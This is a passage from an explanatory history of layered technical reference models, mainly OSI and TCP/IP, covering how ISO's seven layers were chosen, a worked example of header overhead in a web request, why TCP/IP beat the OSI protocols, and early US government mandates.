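# Why some layered technical reference models shaped practice and others were ignored

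## What is a layered reference model, and when does one shape practice?

A reference model is an agreed division of a technical problem into named parts. People use it to organise work and discussion rather than build from it directly. The best-known example is the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 1984 to describe how computers of different makes could exchange data. It divides that job into seven layers, from the signal on the cable up to the program the user runs. ISO committees also wrote a separate set of protocols to fit the model, giving the exact rules for the exchange. Those protocols lost to TCP/IP, the family of protocols the Internet runs on, but engineers still use the model's layer names every day.

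Standards bodies, companies and governments have published models, rating scales and shared catalogues for many other fields, including databases, factories, cloud computing, driving automation, computer security and, more recently, the risks of artificial intelligence. Some changed how people work and others had little effect. Writers on business computing have complained about the models that had little effect. *Reference Model Management*, a paper on models for business and administration, describes how the researchers who produce such models have drifted apart from the firms that might use them, and how little is known about what goes wrong when a firm tries to apply one.

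### Models, services and protocols

Definitions of a reference model from different fields agree fairly well. *Reference Model for Service Oriented Architecture 1.0* (MacKenzie, Laskey et al., 2006) defines it as an abstract framework for understanding the significant entities in an environment and the relationships between them, and for developing consistent standards. OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, published it for service-oriented architecture, a style of building software from separate services that call one another over a network. OASIS's summary of the standard, *Reference Model for Service Oriented Architecture (SOA-RM) v1.0*, adds that a reference model is not directly tied to concrete implementation details and aims at "a common semantics", or terms that keep one meaning across different products.

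Day and Zimmermann, who helped design the OSI model, wrote in *The OSI Reference Model* (1983) that it "cannot be implemented". They compared it to Victorian architecture, which is a set of rules and stylistic conventions rather than a building one can walk into. A working product also requires service definitions, which set out what each layer provides, and protocol specifications, which set out exactly what control information a machine sends and how the receiver interprets it. Many protocols would satisfy the model and fewer would also satisfy the service definitions, but only the protocol specifications are tight enough for two machines to communicate. A buyer therefore cannot tell from vendors' claims of conformance to the OSI model whether two products will work together.

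ISO, which now publishes the standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has held to that position. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994), the second edition of ISO 7498-1, states that the model is "neither an implementation specification for systems" nor a basis for judging whether an implementation conforms. The model's stated purpose is to let international teams of experts work independently on the standards for each layer.

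A layer is one part of a stacked model, and it uses the layer below it and serves the layer above it. A service is what a layer, together with everything beneath it, provides to the layer above on the same machine. An interface is the point where a layer provides its service to the layer above, known in the OSI documents as a "service access point". A protocol is a set of exact rules that let two machines exchange data, and in a stack each protocol runs between the same layer on both machines.

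Packetizer's *The architecture*, a chapter of Larmouth's textbook *Understanding OSI*, follows a programmer across one such boundary. The session layer specification requires the programmer to issue a "T-DATA request" to the transport layer, with the message as its parameter. The programmer then opens the transport specification to find out what to do when a T-DATA request arrives. The service definition that links the two documents exists to ensure that two committees mean the same thing by T-DATA, and the programmer never has to read it. Larmouth concludes that layering is "little more than a documentation tool", and that a name such as "presentation layer" strictly refers to a group of standards and can mislead when people apply it to software.

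A layered model still saves a lot of work. Suppose ten applications have to run over ten kinds of network. If every pairing needs its own specification, the committees must write 100. If they agree on one definition of the network service in the middle, they write that definition, ten specifications for the applications and ten for the networks, 21 in all.

Sets of levels and taxonomies can look just like a stack on a slide. A level is a step on an ordered rating scale, such as a degree of driving automation or of danger. A car or a hazard sits at one level at a time, and level 4 does not depend on level 3. In a stack, one message passes through every layer, and a fault in layer 3 stops everything above it. A taxonomy sorts things into categories and needs neither order nor dependence. Deleting one kind of harm from a risk taxonomy, for example, leaves the rest as they were. Writers do mix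 these words up. Zimmermann, who chaired ISO's working group on OSI architecture, presented the seven layers in *OSI Reference Model* (1980), but the paper refers to a layer of X.25, a standard for public data networks, as "level 3".

Two ideas from economics apply especially to protocols, because a computer can't use a protocol to communicate unless another computer uses it too. A network effect is the gain each user gets when more people use the same thing. For example, each computer that joins a network gives all the others one more machine to communicate with. An installed base is the equipment, software and users already committed to a technology. Replacing equipment and retraining staff cost money, so a rival technology has to be better by enough to justify the cost of switching.

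### How ISO arrived at seven layers

ISO created its subcommittee for Open Systems Interconnection in 1977, and the members first met in March 1978. By then, each computer manufacturer had developed its own conventions for connecting its machines. After less than 18 months of discussion, the subcommittee sent a layered architecture to its parent committee, which adopted it at the end of 1979 as the basis for writing protocols. Day and Zimmermann explain that the subcommittee hurried because it had to write standards that "emerging products could converge to" before any commercial practice had settled, whereas a standards committee normally codifies existing commercial practice. By their account, the model became an international standard in the spring of 1983, though the first edition is dated 1984.

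The table lists the layers from top to bottom, with the principles that Zimmermann gave for each and the nearest counterpart in TCP/IP.

| OSI layer | What it does | Zimmermann's principles | Nearest TCP/IP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Application | Gives programs their access to communication with programs elsewhere | none cited | Application |
| 6 Presentation | Settles a common representation for the data | 3 and 4 | Application |
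| 5 Session | Organises and synchronises the dialogue | 3 and 4 | none named |
| 4 Transport | Carries data between the two end machines, reliably and at least cost | none cited | Transport |
| 3 Network | Routes and relays data across intermediate machines | 3, 5 and 7 | Internet |
| 2 Data link | Moves data over one link; detects errors and may correct them | 3, 5 and 8 | Link |
| 1 Physical | Transmits bits over a medium such as copper or fibre | 3, 5 and 8 | no separate layer |

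Some adjacent layers are easy to confuse. The network layer works at every machine along the route, including those that only pass data on, and hides the differences between kinds of network. The transport layer works only in the two machines at the ends and leaves all routing to the network layer. The session layer manages whose turn it is to send and where the two sides can resume after a break. The presentation layer handles the form of the content, so that two computers that store the same record differently can use a shared encoding to exchange it.

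Zimmermann listed thirteen principles for drawing the boundaries between layers. The first is to avoid creating so many layers that engineers struggle to describe and integrate them. Others are to place a boundary where the service description can be small and little traffic crosses, to separate layers where the process or technology clearly differs (principle 3), and to keep similar functions together (principle 4). Principle 5 reads "Select boundaries at a point which past experience has demonstrated to be successful." Principle 7 is to place a boundary wherever a standard interface might one day be useful, and principle 8 is to create a new layer wherever data handling needs a different degree of abstraction. The designers also wanted to be able to redesign a layer completely, as hardware and software improved, without disturbing its neighbours. The last three principles concern sublayers.

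These rules can conflict. Principle 3 adds layers while the first principle limits them, and Zimmermann did not say how to weigh them. He justified the physical layer by the variety of media a network has to use, the data link layer by the error rate of telephone lines and the established procedures for coping with it, and the network layer by the fact that some machines only forward data for others. He invoked principle 5, past experience, for these three layers but for none above them. He based the session and presentation layers on principles 3 and 4, which depend on judgements about what differs and what belongs together.

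His survey of existing protocols shows the same break. Standards already existed for the physical and data link layers, and he thought the remaining work was mainly to relate them to the model. He could start from part of X.25 for the network layer. He found no standard for the transport layer, but there were several proposals and much experience. He found neither a standard nor a proposal for the session layer, since most networks treated its functions as part of something higher up. So the lower part of the model recorded what engineers had already learned to do, while the upper part, which engineers have argued about ever since, was largely a forecast of what they would find convenient.

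ISO/IEC (1994) concede in a note that the committee may struggle to prove its choice of seven layers is "the best possible solution". Larmouth arrives at seven by asking which problems recur in every application, but leaves readers to judge whether six or eight would have worked better. The second edition keeps the thirteen principles with small changes of wording. Zimmermann's tenth principle gave each layer "interfaces" only with the layers directly above and below it. The later text has "boundaries" instead, and a note adds that OSI does not require anyone to standardise the interfaces inside a machine. The larger change added connectionless transmission, in which a machine sends data without first setting up a connection. The International Telecommunication Union publishes the identical text as Recommendation X.200, *Information technology* (1994), which it lists as in force and offers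 free.

### The four layers of TCP/IP

The Internet's engineers also describe their protocols in layers. *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (Braden, 1989), an official specification of the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists four. The link layer covers whatever a computer needs to use the network it is directly attached to, and there are as many link protocols as there are kinds of network. The internet layer consists chiefly of the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries data from source to destination but may deliver it damaged, duplicated, out of order or not at all. The transport layer includes the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which repairs those faults, and the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which does not. The application layer covers everything else. Braden compares it with OSI's presentation and application layers combined, and leaves the session layer out of the comparison.

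The purpose of the two documents separates them more than their number of layers. In *Response*, a 2019 defence of the OSI model on the networking blog ipSpace.net, a network engineer argues that three, four, five or seven layers will all do, provided that the model contains every function needed to get data from one host to another. Braden's layers organise requirements for people who write network software. The words MUST, SHOULD and MAY have fixed meanings, and an implementation that misses a single MUST for one of its protocols is not compliant. ISO/IEC rule out using their model to judge whether implementations comply.

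Braden adopted the layers for simplicity and clarity, but he also called strict layering "an imperfect model" and told implementers that good designs often break it. One of his examples is the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP), which reports errors. IP carries ICMP messages just as it carries TCP's, which would place ICMP in a layer above IP, but the Internet's engineers treat it as an integral part of IP.

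### One web request, in bytes

Suppose a browser sends a web server a request of 1,460 bytes, which is long for a request but is the most that usually fits in one TCP segment. Web traffic today is normally encrypted, and some of it uses UDP, but this example uses plain text over TCP to keep the arithmetic simple.

The browser composes the request in the application layer and passes it down. In the transport layer, the TCP software puts a header of 20 bytes in front, with the numbers that the receiver needs to put pieces back in order. Braden's name for the result is a segment, here of 1,480 bytes. In the internet layer the IP software adds another 20 bytes, including the addresses of the two machines, which makes a datagram of 1,500 bytes. The link layer, which in an office is usually Ethernet, adds 14 bytes in front and 4 behind. The finished frame has 1,518 bytes, and Lost in Transit's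 *MSS, MSS Clamping, PMTUD, and MTU* (2024), a network engineer's explanation of packet sizes, sets out the same sum:

1,460 + 20 + 20 + 18 = 1,518

The layers' headers and trailer take up 58 bytes, or 3.8 per cent of the frame. Ethernet, the lowest layer, limits the frame's size. Its original standard of 1985, Lost in Transit explains, set the largest frame at 1,518 bytes, which leaves 1,500 for the datagram and 1,460 for the application. The RFC Editor's *A Standard for the Transmission of IP Datagrams over Ethernet Networks* (April 1984), which sets the rule for sending IP over Ethernet, gives the same 1,500 but mistakenly makes it the minimum length of the data field. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2001) corrects this to "maximum".

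Overhead takes up a larger share of smaller frames. A 300-byte request needs the same 58 bytes of wrapping, about 16 per cent of the total. A single byte of data would travel in a 64-byte frame, because Ethernet pads anything shorter. *TCP Options and Maximum Segment Size (MSS)* (Borman, 2012) gives 40 bytes for the header of IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol. With that header, the room for data in a full frame falls to 1,440 bytes and the overhead rises to about 5 per cent.

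On the way to the server the frame reaches a router, a machine that joins two networks. The router strips off the Ethernet bytes, reads the destination in the IP header, and wraps the datagram in a new frame for the next link, which may be a fibre line that doesn't use Ethernet. It does not need to read the TCP header or the request. The server unwraps the layers in reverse order and hands 1,460 bytes to its web software. Both sets of designers wanted this independence between layers, which lets an office replace its cables with radio without anyone rewriting the browser. The frame has no separate header for OSI's session or presentation layer.

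### Three kinds of influence

A model can shape practice by giving people terms they use, by determining how manufacturers build products, or by appearing in rules and contracts. Each kind of influence can occur without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

A model's vocabulary is the easiest part of it to adopt. Good evidence of adoption is that people use its terms unprompted when writing about something else, in fault reports, job advertisements, product manuals and other standards. Being able to name the layers is weaker evidence. Larmouth expected most of his readers to know the names of the seven layers before they opened his book, but that shows only that somebody had taught them. Use counts for more when two people from different firms settle a practical matter with a term, such as where a fault lies, and neither has to explain it. The OSI committee planned for this kind of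 influence. ISO/IEC ask the drafters of any standard that claims consistency with the model to declare that it uses the model's concepts "with identical definitions and terminology".

A word can spread while its meaning shifts, so a careful test compares usage with the original definition. In the comments under *Response*, one reader argued that the standard assigns functions to layers, and that a protocol such as Ethernet performs functions from several of them. The blogger replied by citing a clause under which machines exchange information at each layer through that layer's protocol. Both positions have some support in the standard, which defines a layer's protocol by the functions it serves. Engineers who call Ethernet "layer 2" are using a shorthand that the committee did not write, but other engineers easily understand it.

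Influence on products is harder to establish. The model's boundaries have to appear in the products, as interfaces in the source code or as points where a buyer can swap one maker's part for another's. But principle 5 told the committee to place boundaries where existing practice already had them, so a match between the physical layer and a 1980 modem may only show that the committee had looked at modems. A design that changed after the model appeared, or an engineer's record citing the model as the reason for a design, would be better evidence. Larmouth found early and prototype software whose structure followed the layers closely, with interfaces much like the service definitions. He attributed this to the makers' choice, since nothing in the OSI standards required it, and added that the match was seldom perfect.

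Rules provide the clearest evidence because a mandate, meaning a rule by a government or funder that requires the use of a standard, has a text and a date, as does a purchasing contract. The text proves only that its drafters knew of the model. Proof that the rule changed anything has to come from its application, such as bids that a buyer rejected, certificates that a laboratory refused, fines, or waivers, which show that somebody at least had to ask for an exemption. To be enforceable, a rule also has to name protocols or tests. ISO/IEC exclude their model as a basis for judging products, so an inspector would have nothing to check if a contract required only conformance to the seven layers.

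The same test applies to rating scales and taxonomies, with one adjustment. They do not divide a product into parts, so they seldom determine its design the way a boundary between layers can. They tend to affect products through rules that attach duties to a level or category, so the adjusted test is whether anyone changed or withheld a product because of its level or category.

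## Why did computer networks adopt TCP/IP and not the OSI protocols?

In the mid-1980s governments, telephone companies and most large computer makers expected the OSI protocols to become the world's standard for computer networks. Ten years later the standard was TCP/IP. Participants and historians have attributed this to TCP/IP's head start, its free software, rivalries inside ISO's committees, technical quality, and American research money. The evidence best supports working software as the main reason. TCP/IP connected machines from different makers years before comparable OSI products could, public money paid for much of that lead, and ISO's way of reaching agreement made the lead hard to close.

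### Datagrams and virtual circuits

TCP/IP and the OSI protocols grew out of the same argument in the 1970s. Network engineers agreed on packet switching, which cuts a message into blocks called packets and sends each one separately, but disagreed about how much the network itself should do. In the datagram design, which Louis Pouzin developed for the French research network Cyclades, the sender arranges nothing in advance and every packet travels independently. With virtual circuits, the network first sets up a connection, as a telephone exchange does for a call, and then passes the packets along it. The historian Andrew Russell (2013) explains in *The Internet That Wasn't* that IBM and the European telephone monopolies favoured virtual circuits to protect revenue from their existing businesses.

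In October 1972 designers from several countries formed the International Network Working Group to find a way of joining their networks. The group produced two datagram proposals. One, by Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, let the machines between networks cut a packet at any byte. The other, by Hubert Zimmermann and Michel Elie of Cyclades, required every network to carry pieces of a fixed size. In his 2011 eyewitness account, *INWG and the Conception of the Internet*, Alexander McKenzie recalls seeing "almost no significant differences" between them. In July 1975 he, Cerf, Zimmermann and Roger Scantlebury of Britain's National Physical Laboratory met in London and merged the two proposals in less than a week.

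The group then offered the merged protocol to the International Telegraph and Telephone Consultative Committee (CCITT), where the telephone companies set their standards. The CCITT's engineers rejected it as too risky and untested. Russell dates the rejection to 1975. McKenzie, working from his almost complete set of the group's papers, puts the members' postal vote between 1 December 1975 and 15 January 1976 (25.8 in favour, 7.5 against and 8.7 abstaining, since an organisation could split its vote). The chairman sent the proposal to CCITT and ISO only after the vote, so the formal rejection came in 1976. Russell also suggests that the rejection discouraged Cerf and led him to resign as chairman in late 1975, but McKenzie's dates rule that out unless the telephone engineers had already made their opinion plain. In 1976, CCITT published its own standard, X.25, which used virtual circuits.

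The datagram engineers split as well. The British and French groups announced they would convert to the merged protocol. Kahn, of the US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA), said its researchers were too close to finishing their own version to change. McKenzie thinks Kahn was mistaken or had other motives, because the design went through at least four revisions before the final TCP/IP specification of 1980. DARPA's researchers continued with TCP/IP, and many of the others moved to ISO.

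### The OSI committee under Bachman

In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry asked ISO to write standards for what they called open working. They wanted computers of different makes to exchange data, and they wanted a way to compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. ISO, unlike CCITT, already had committees on computing and seemed more likely to accept datagrams. It chose Charles Bachman, an American database expert, as chairman. Bachman took the idea of layers partly from databases and partly from Systems Network Architecture, IBM's 1974 network design. IBM's design connected terminals to a central computer, but Bachman wanted to connect computers as equals. General Motors, with dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers using incompatible machines, became one of OSI's leading supporters.

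Bachman had doubts from the beginning. In a 1978 talk, he asked his audience to imagine ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations reaching any agreement in the foreseeable future.

The committee's draft of late 1979 followed the telephone companies in assuming that machines always set up a connection before they exchange data. *ISO/OSI (Open Systems Interconnection)*, a chapter of History of Computer Communications that draws on James Pelkey's interviews with participants, describes how the datagram engineers responded. The US National Bureau of Standards wanted the American government to adopt OSI, but the Bureau's own network used datagrams, as did Ethernet and other leading local networks. American companies preferred their own technologies and doubted the value of international standards, so the Bureau turned to the European Computer Manufacturers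 Association. In early 1980 the association proposed four classes of transport protocol, ranging from a minimal one for networks with connections to one much like TCP. John Heafner, who ran the Bureau's networking work, recalled pushing definitions of the Defense Department's protocols "written in ISO-ese".

Zimmermann had just joined the research institute of the French telephone authority and still led work on the reference model at ISO, so both sides trusted him as a go-between. In August 1980 ISO and CCITT jointly gave the transport proposal tentative support. That November about 200 people met in Berlin to vote on the model. The American delegation, led by an IBM employee, wanted to publish it as a technical report, not as a standard. Then a British delegate criticized the model's English and told people who had worked on it for nearly three years that his country's experts would put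 it in the waste basket. Zimmermann recalled that this speech ended the opposition. The Americans abstained and the model was approved.

The compromise kept everyone in the project, but it had drawbacks. Ivo Maathuis and Wim Smit found in *The Battle Between Standards* (2003) that the final transport standard had five classes, each doing part of the job. The reference model also covered only connection-based communication until ISO's Addendum 1 (1987) added connectionless transmission.

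Sources differ by a year on when ISO published the model. Russell's text gives 1984, but the timeline beside it gives May 1983. The catalogue entry for the first edition, ISO's *Information processing systems* (1984), gives 1 October 1984, and ISO's page for the 1994 edition also dates the first to 1984. ISO probably approved the text in spring 1983, the date Day and Zimmermann give, and published it in October 1984.

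### Waiting for OSI products

Support for OSI kept growing through the mid-1980s. Digital Equipment, Honeywell and IBM invested heavily in it, European governments backed it, and even the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP, planned to require OSI in the computers it bought.

Customers were already moving from OSI to TCP/IP in the late 1980s. Dave Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, a message to a mailing list on Internet history, recalls managing the development of commercial software for both families of protocols at that time. When his department asked customers what they would need to move from TCP/IP to OSI, they said they needed help moving from OSI to TCP/IP. ISO itself was a customer, and its IT manager told Crocker that he had an operational requirement that only TCP/IP could satisfy.

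In May 1989 Brian Carpenter, who worked at the physics laboratory CERN and had supported OSI, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" to the association of European research networks. Russell reports that the talk received a standing ovation. Carpenter (2016), in *First Eurociscos*, remembers giving a mixed answer, but says the audience's reaction was "conclusively" yes. In January 1990 he and two colleagues advised the association to accept TCP/IP "for immediate use" as a complement to OSI. Carpenter considers the contest over by 1991, though he says some people had not noticed. Maathuis and Smit put the end in 1994, when European governments gave up their OSI-only policy.

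### The dispute of 1992

The Internet's growth nearly gave an OSI protocol a second chance. Internet Protocol (IP) addresses had 32 bits, enough in theory for about four billion machines, but the way they were divided between networks wasted many. Routers also had to keep track of a fast-growing number of networks. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a small group that oversaw the Internet's technical development, discussed both problems in Kobe, Japan, in June 1992. It proposed basing the next version of IP on the ConnectionLess Network Protocol (CLNP), OSI's nearest equivalent to IP.

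The IAB's *IP Version 7* (1992) gives the board's reasons for favoring CLNP. CLNP had addresses of up to 20 bytes, against 4 in IP, and several implementations already existed, so nobody would have to design a protocol from scratch. TCP would run on CLNP as it had on IP. The board admitted that CLNP shared some of IP's limits, such as a maximum packet size of 64 kilobytes, and insisted that the Internet's own bodies keep control of any changes.

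Craig Partridge (1992), in *IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake*, a message sent the day after the board announced its choice of CLNP, expected every future change to the protocol to need ISO's approval. If the Internet's engineers went ahead without it, he wrote, manufacturers would have to support two versions of CLNP. He added that CLNP could not yet send one message to many receivers at once, which IP already could. Steve Deering (1992), replying the same day, objected that CLNP's addresses were too long and its headers slower for software to process. He was also dismayed that a closed meeting had settled the matter when the Internet's engineering managers had recommended six months of evaluation. Another reply defended the board's choice, arguing that engineers had some experience with CLNP and that the people behind it already attended the Internet's meetings as well as ISO's.

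The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the Internet's standards, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 13 to 17 July. Russell describes the episode as a "palace revolt" in which hundreds of engineers howled in protest and "sacked their leaders for their heresy". He takes it as proof that the Internet community was too biased to accept any technical insight from OSI.

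Crocker was on the steering group that managed the IETF's work, and he calls this "a gross mischaracterization". By his account, CLNP had a reasonable chance against the other candidates, and its technical merit had impressed him. The anger came from the board's decision to end the debate early. Another veteran, Tony Li, offered a milder reading, that the board had only put CLNP in the lead. Crocker rejected this too, quoting the board's minutes, which propose CLNP "as the starting point". John Day, who helped design both ARPANET protocols and OSI, told him that the rules for choosing the new protocol had excluded CLNP from the outset. Crocker replied that this was not true before Kobe.

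The messages of July 1992 partly support each of them. Partridge's main complaint was about ISO, so the hostility Russell describes did exist. Deering's complaint about procedure matches Crocker's memory, but Deering was not neutral, since he later wrote one of the proposals that became IPv6, the version of IP that the IETF eventually chose. "Sacked" is too strong for what followed the meeting. Steve Crocker (1994) reports in *The Process for Organization of Internet Standards Working Group (POISED)* that Cerf, by then president of the Internet Society, called for a working group on how the Internet's bodies chose their leaders. The group formed in August, with Steve Crocker as chairman. The revolt changed how engineers selected the board, but that took months.

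### The head start and the money behind it

In *OSI*, a message in the same mailing-list discussion, Noel Chiappa (2013) thinks Russell's history is pretty accurate but focuses too much on committees. He argues that whatever start date one picks for the race, TCP/IP already had the larger installed base, and network effects kept adding to it.

The figures that Maathuis and Smit collected on the spread of the two networks fit his argument. In 1990 the Internet joined more than 3,000 networks and about 200,000 computers. The number of countries using OSI rose from 25 in April 1992 to 31 in January 1993 and then stayed flat, while the Internet kept spreading. Their figures for multinational companies fit less well. Between 1989 and 1991, TCP/IP's share of those companies' network traffic rose from 15 to 18 per cent, and OSI's rose from 2 to an estimated 4 per cent. Around four-fifths of the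 traffic therefore used something else, presumably mostly manufacturers' own systems such as IBM's. If the largest installed base always won, one of those systems would have won instead of TCP/IP.

Those systems did not easily connect computers from different makers, which both OSI and TCP/IP promised to do. Donne Pinsky's 1992 trade article *In Search of Open Systems* described business users who were still waiting for OSI and meanwhile joined their networks with whatever equipment they could buy. In 1994 NIST, formerly the Bureau of Standards, thought the outcome might have been quite different if OSI products had been widely available at competitive prices before the Internet protocols became entrenched. Crocker similarly argues that OSI created the market demand and TCP/IP satisfied it.

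American public money gave TCP/IP much of its lead. McKenzie believes that the protocol DARPA chose became dominant simply because DARPA had a bigger research budget than the other research organisations. Lawrence Landweber (2015), in *Untold Internet*, adds that DARPA and the National Science Foundation remained committed during the 1980s, while most European governments refused to fund Internet research. Landweber helped build one of the American networks, so he would naturally credit its funders.

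European governments also spent public money on OSI. Landweber says that the non-American world wasted billions of dollars on the contest, and Carpenter (2013), in *How OSI looked in 1988/89*, mentions COSINE, a European project to provide OSI services to researchers. So the amount of money alone cannot explain the result. The American agencies paid for software and a network that thousands of researchers used every day, and those users found faults and asked for improvements. OSI's sponsors paid for services whose standards were often unfinished.

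*The Business of Internetworking* (2022), by Russell, Pelkey and Robbins, argues that historians have given government and universities too much of the credit. It follows start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which grew because large organisations urgently wanted to connect their computers. These customers spent their own money, though some of the equipment they bought was for protocols that the government had paid to develop.

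### Free code against paid paper

DARPA and the Defense Communications Agency paid researchers to put the Internet protocols into popular operating systems, most importantly the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. Universities used it widely, so many computer scientists received TCP/IP with a system they already ran. In a 1989 magazine article that Maathuis and Smit quote, the manager of a European network of Unix users said that TCP/IP needed only Unix and a modem.

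ISO sold the OSI standards as individual paper copies, so they cost money even before anyone wrote software. The technology writer Carl Malamud warned in 1990 that the price kept students and professionals from learning the protocols. The 1994 edition of the reference model still cost about $100 in 2003, although ISO no longer charges for it. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was more complete and more elaborate than TCP/IP, but that a manager could load TCP/IP for free.

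A hundred dollars is a trivial sum for a company that builds network equipment, so the price of the documents probably mattered mostly in universities. Turning them into products cost much more. *2783 ISO OSI*, an industry report, blames OSI's failure on protocols that were too expensive and complex compared with their rivals. But TCP/IP was not always free either. Crocker's customers were paying for commercial versions, and some of them already had OSI products. Free code does explain how TCP/IP spread in the early 1980s among researchers, who later trained or advised the companies.

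### A committee of rivals

Russell mostly blames ISO's openness for OSI's failure. Any interested party could help write OSI, including the companies it threatened. He quotes Day, a member of the American delegation, who wrote in 2008 that IBM's representatives stepped into other delegates' disputes and "played them like a violin". Every standard had to pass through four stages, and delegates objected even to the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply".

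Day was present, but he published this account about thirty years later, and it doesn't show how long IBM's tactics delayed the work. They apparently did not delay the reference model much, because the subcommittee drafted it in less than 18 months and pushed it through in Berlin against the wishes of an American delegation led by someone from IBM. IBM also invested in OSI itself. If rivals slowed anything down, it was the protocols that came afterwards.

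The evidence for the effects of the compromises is better, because much of it dates from the time. Maathuis and Smit quote trade magazines from 1987 that describe them. The transport standard offered so many options that a complete test of one product would have taken 100 million trials. ISO had to invent a new kind of document to specify which options a product should use, and an official involved expected to publish two versions because Europe and the United States wanted different things. The telephone companies and the computer makers each developed the parts of the session layer they needed, so no single solution emerged there either.

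Crocker, who thought both communities had good engineers, attributes the difference to how each side handled long lists of requirements. An OSI committee tried to satisfy everything on everyone's list. The Internet's engineers looked for what the lists had in common, released that, and extended it after gaining some experience with it. A smaller first version could therefore reach users years earlier.

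Day replied to Crocker that all processes that work by consensus have OSI's faults. Crocker denied it, at least for the IETF of those years. But in *The Great Debate*, Carpenter (2026) cites a complaint he found in his old email from May 1994 that the IETF was becoming "more and more like ISO". In early 1995 the chairman of an IETF working group reported that companies were turning to private technology because the standards took too long. By then TCP/IP had won, and it survived the delays. An open committee seems to do the most damage when users have nothing to use in the meantime, as happened with OSI for most of the 1980s.

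Russell told the story differently in a 2006 article, which relied on the records of the ARPANET and the Internet and presented OSI as something the Internet's designers wanted to avoid. OSI veterans wrote to him afterwards. A sidebar in the web version of *OSI*, his 2013 article in IEEE Spectrum, describes how Day told him he had missed the full scope of the story. Russell says it took him a while to cool down. He then interviewed participants in the United States and France and worked in the archives of the Charles Babbage Institute. The later account draws on a wider range of witnesses and treats the OSI engineers as serious people with a difficult task. It also relies on their memories for some of its best stories, including the one about IBM, just as the earlier account relied on the Internet's side.

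### Quality or lock-in?

Some economists argue that an inferior technology can win because people adopted it early and then could not afford to switch. This is lock-in, an extreme case of path dependency, the general tendency of earlier choices to shape later ones. The economist Paul David made the typewriter's QWERTY keyboard the standard example. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed it and other examples in a book of 1999, and distinguished three degrees of path dependency:

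- First-degree path dependency is only the durability of a decision. A family buys a house knowing that it will be slightly too large at first and slightly too small later, and has no cause for regret.
- Second-degree path dependency arises when people choose sensibly on the information they have, and later events show that another choice would have been better.
- Third-degree path dependency occurs when people end up with the worse option although a better one was available and they knew about it. Only this kind, according to Liebowitz and Margolis, amounts to a market failure.

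Maathuis and Smit tested whether TCP/IP's victory was a case of third-degree path dependence. They used Liebowitz and Margolis's method of reading what expert reviewers wrote in technical magazines when customers were choosing, which assumes that buyers had no better information. Most of their extracts come from *Data Communications* between 1987 and 1990, and a few come from books and government reports. They measured market success by counting networks and countries, which they considered more suitable than counting computers.

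Some reviewers saw advantages in OSI. William Stallings, a writer on networking, judged in May 1988 that TCP and IP were nearly as capable as their OSI equivalents, but that the Internet's programs for file transfer, mail and remote login were years behind OSI's. Others praised OSI's security. But reviewers also complained that OSI was slow, late and full of options, and that some makers left out parts of the standard to save money, so their products failed to work together.

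Liebowitz and Margolis call a standard superior only if it is worth more to its users than its rival would be at the same market share. The table sorts the reviewers' judgements by whether they would pass that test.

| Point of comparison | Reviewers preferred | Depends on market share? |
|---|---|---|
| Core transport and network functions | Neither, by much | No |
| File transfer, mail, remote login | OSI | No |
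| Security | OSI | No |
| Speed and simplicity | TCP/IP | No |
| Price of the standards | TCP/IP | No |
| Products available when needed | TCP/IP | Partly |
| Engineers with experience of it | TCP/IP | Yes |

Maathuis and Smit conclude that the judgements of the time favoured TCP/IP in many respects, and they find no third-degree path dependency. They also rule out the second degree, because the choice still looked right in 2003, which leaves at most the first. They do not rule out network effects, but argue that any lock-in did no harm because nothing better was available. They add that the Internet's engineers adopted some of OSI's better ideas, such as its directory service, which narrowed the gap in quality.

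Their study refutes the simplest version of the lock-in story, in which buyers passed over a better product that was available. It is weaker evidence that TCP/IP won on quality, because two of TCP/IP's advantages in the table came at least partly from its lead, and without them the comparison is fairly even. Maathuis and Smit concede that reviewers may have counted market share and availability as quality, and that interviews with the network managers who made the choices would help. Speed is also disputed. The University of Cambridge's *OSI*, a critique of the model and its critics, argues that OSI's transport and network protocols could be almost as efficient as TCP/IP, and that some implementations were.

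Their two examples of networks that escaped lock-in are also weak, because neither shows that users of TCP/IP could have left it for something better. The Dutch university network SURFnet added a direct IP service to its X.25 network in 1992, after showing that IP ran nearly five times faster that way than over X.25. This moved SURFnet towards the larger and faster-growing network, as a theory of network effects would predict. The ARPANET replaced its original protocol with TCP/IP in 1983, but the funding agency made that decision and the users had to follow.

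The shortage of addresses is the best candidate for a lasting drawback of choosing TCP/IP. Maathuis and Smit thought that IPv6, which engineers had been introducing since about 2000, might solve it. By Russell's figures, IPv6 carried only about 1 per cent of Internet traffic in 2013, some twenty years after the dispute over CLNP. Organisations that chose TCP/IP in the 1980s could not have known how fast the Internet would grow, and the OSI protocol they passed over had much longer addresses. That looks like second-degree path dependency, although CLNP would have had drawbacks of its own, including those that Deering listed.

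## Why did some government mandates work while the order to buy OSI failed?

In the 1980s the United States government supported both TCP/IP and OSI. Its research agencies paid engineers to write TCP/IP software and required the protocols on the networks they funded. Its purchasing officials ordered every federal agency to buy OSI products starting in August 1990, and withdrew the order less than five years later. The research agencies had the easier task because their software already worked and they controlled the networks. Anyone who refused TCP/IP could not connect, while an agency that avoided OSI could carry on much as before.

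### Orders from the agencies that ran the networks

In December 1978 the Defense Department made TCP/IP compulsory on its packet networks for computers that might have to communicate across network boundaries. *A DoD Statement on the NRC Report* (Postel, 1985) lists two later memoranda that reaffirmed the requirement, in April 1980 and March 1982, so the first order evidently had not been enough. A deadline completed the change on the research networks. *Data Communications Strategy* (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996), a review of network technology written for the Internal Revenue Service, reports that the move to TCP/IP accelerated in January 1983, when DARPA required it on every computer connected to its research networks. The ARPANET switched completely that month.

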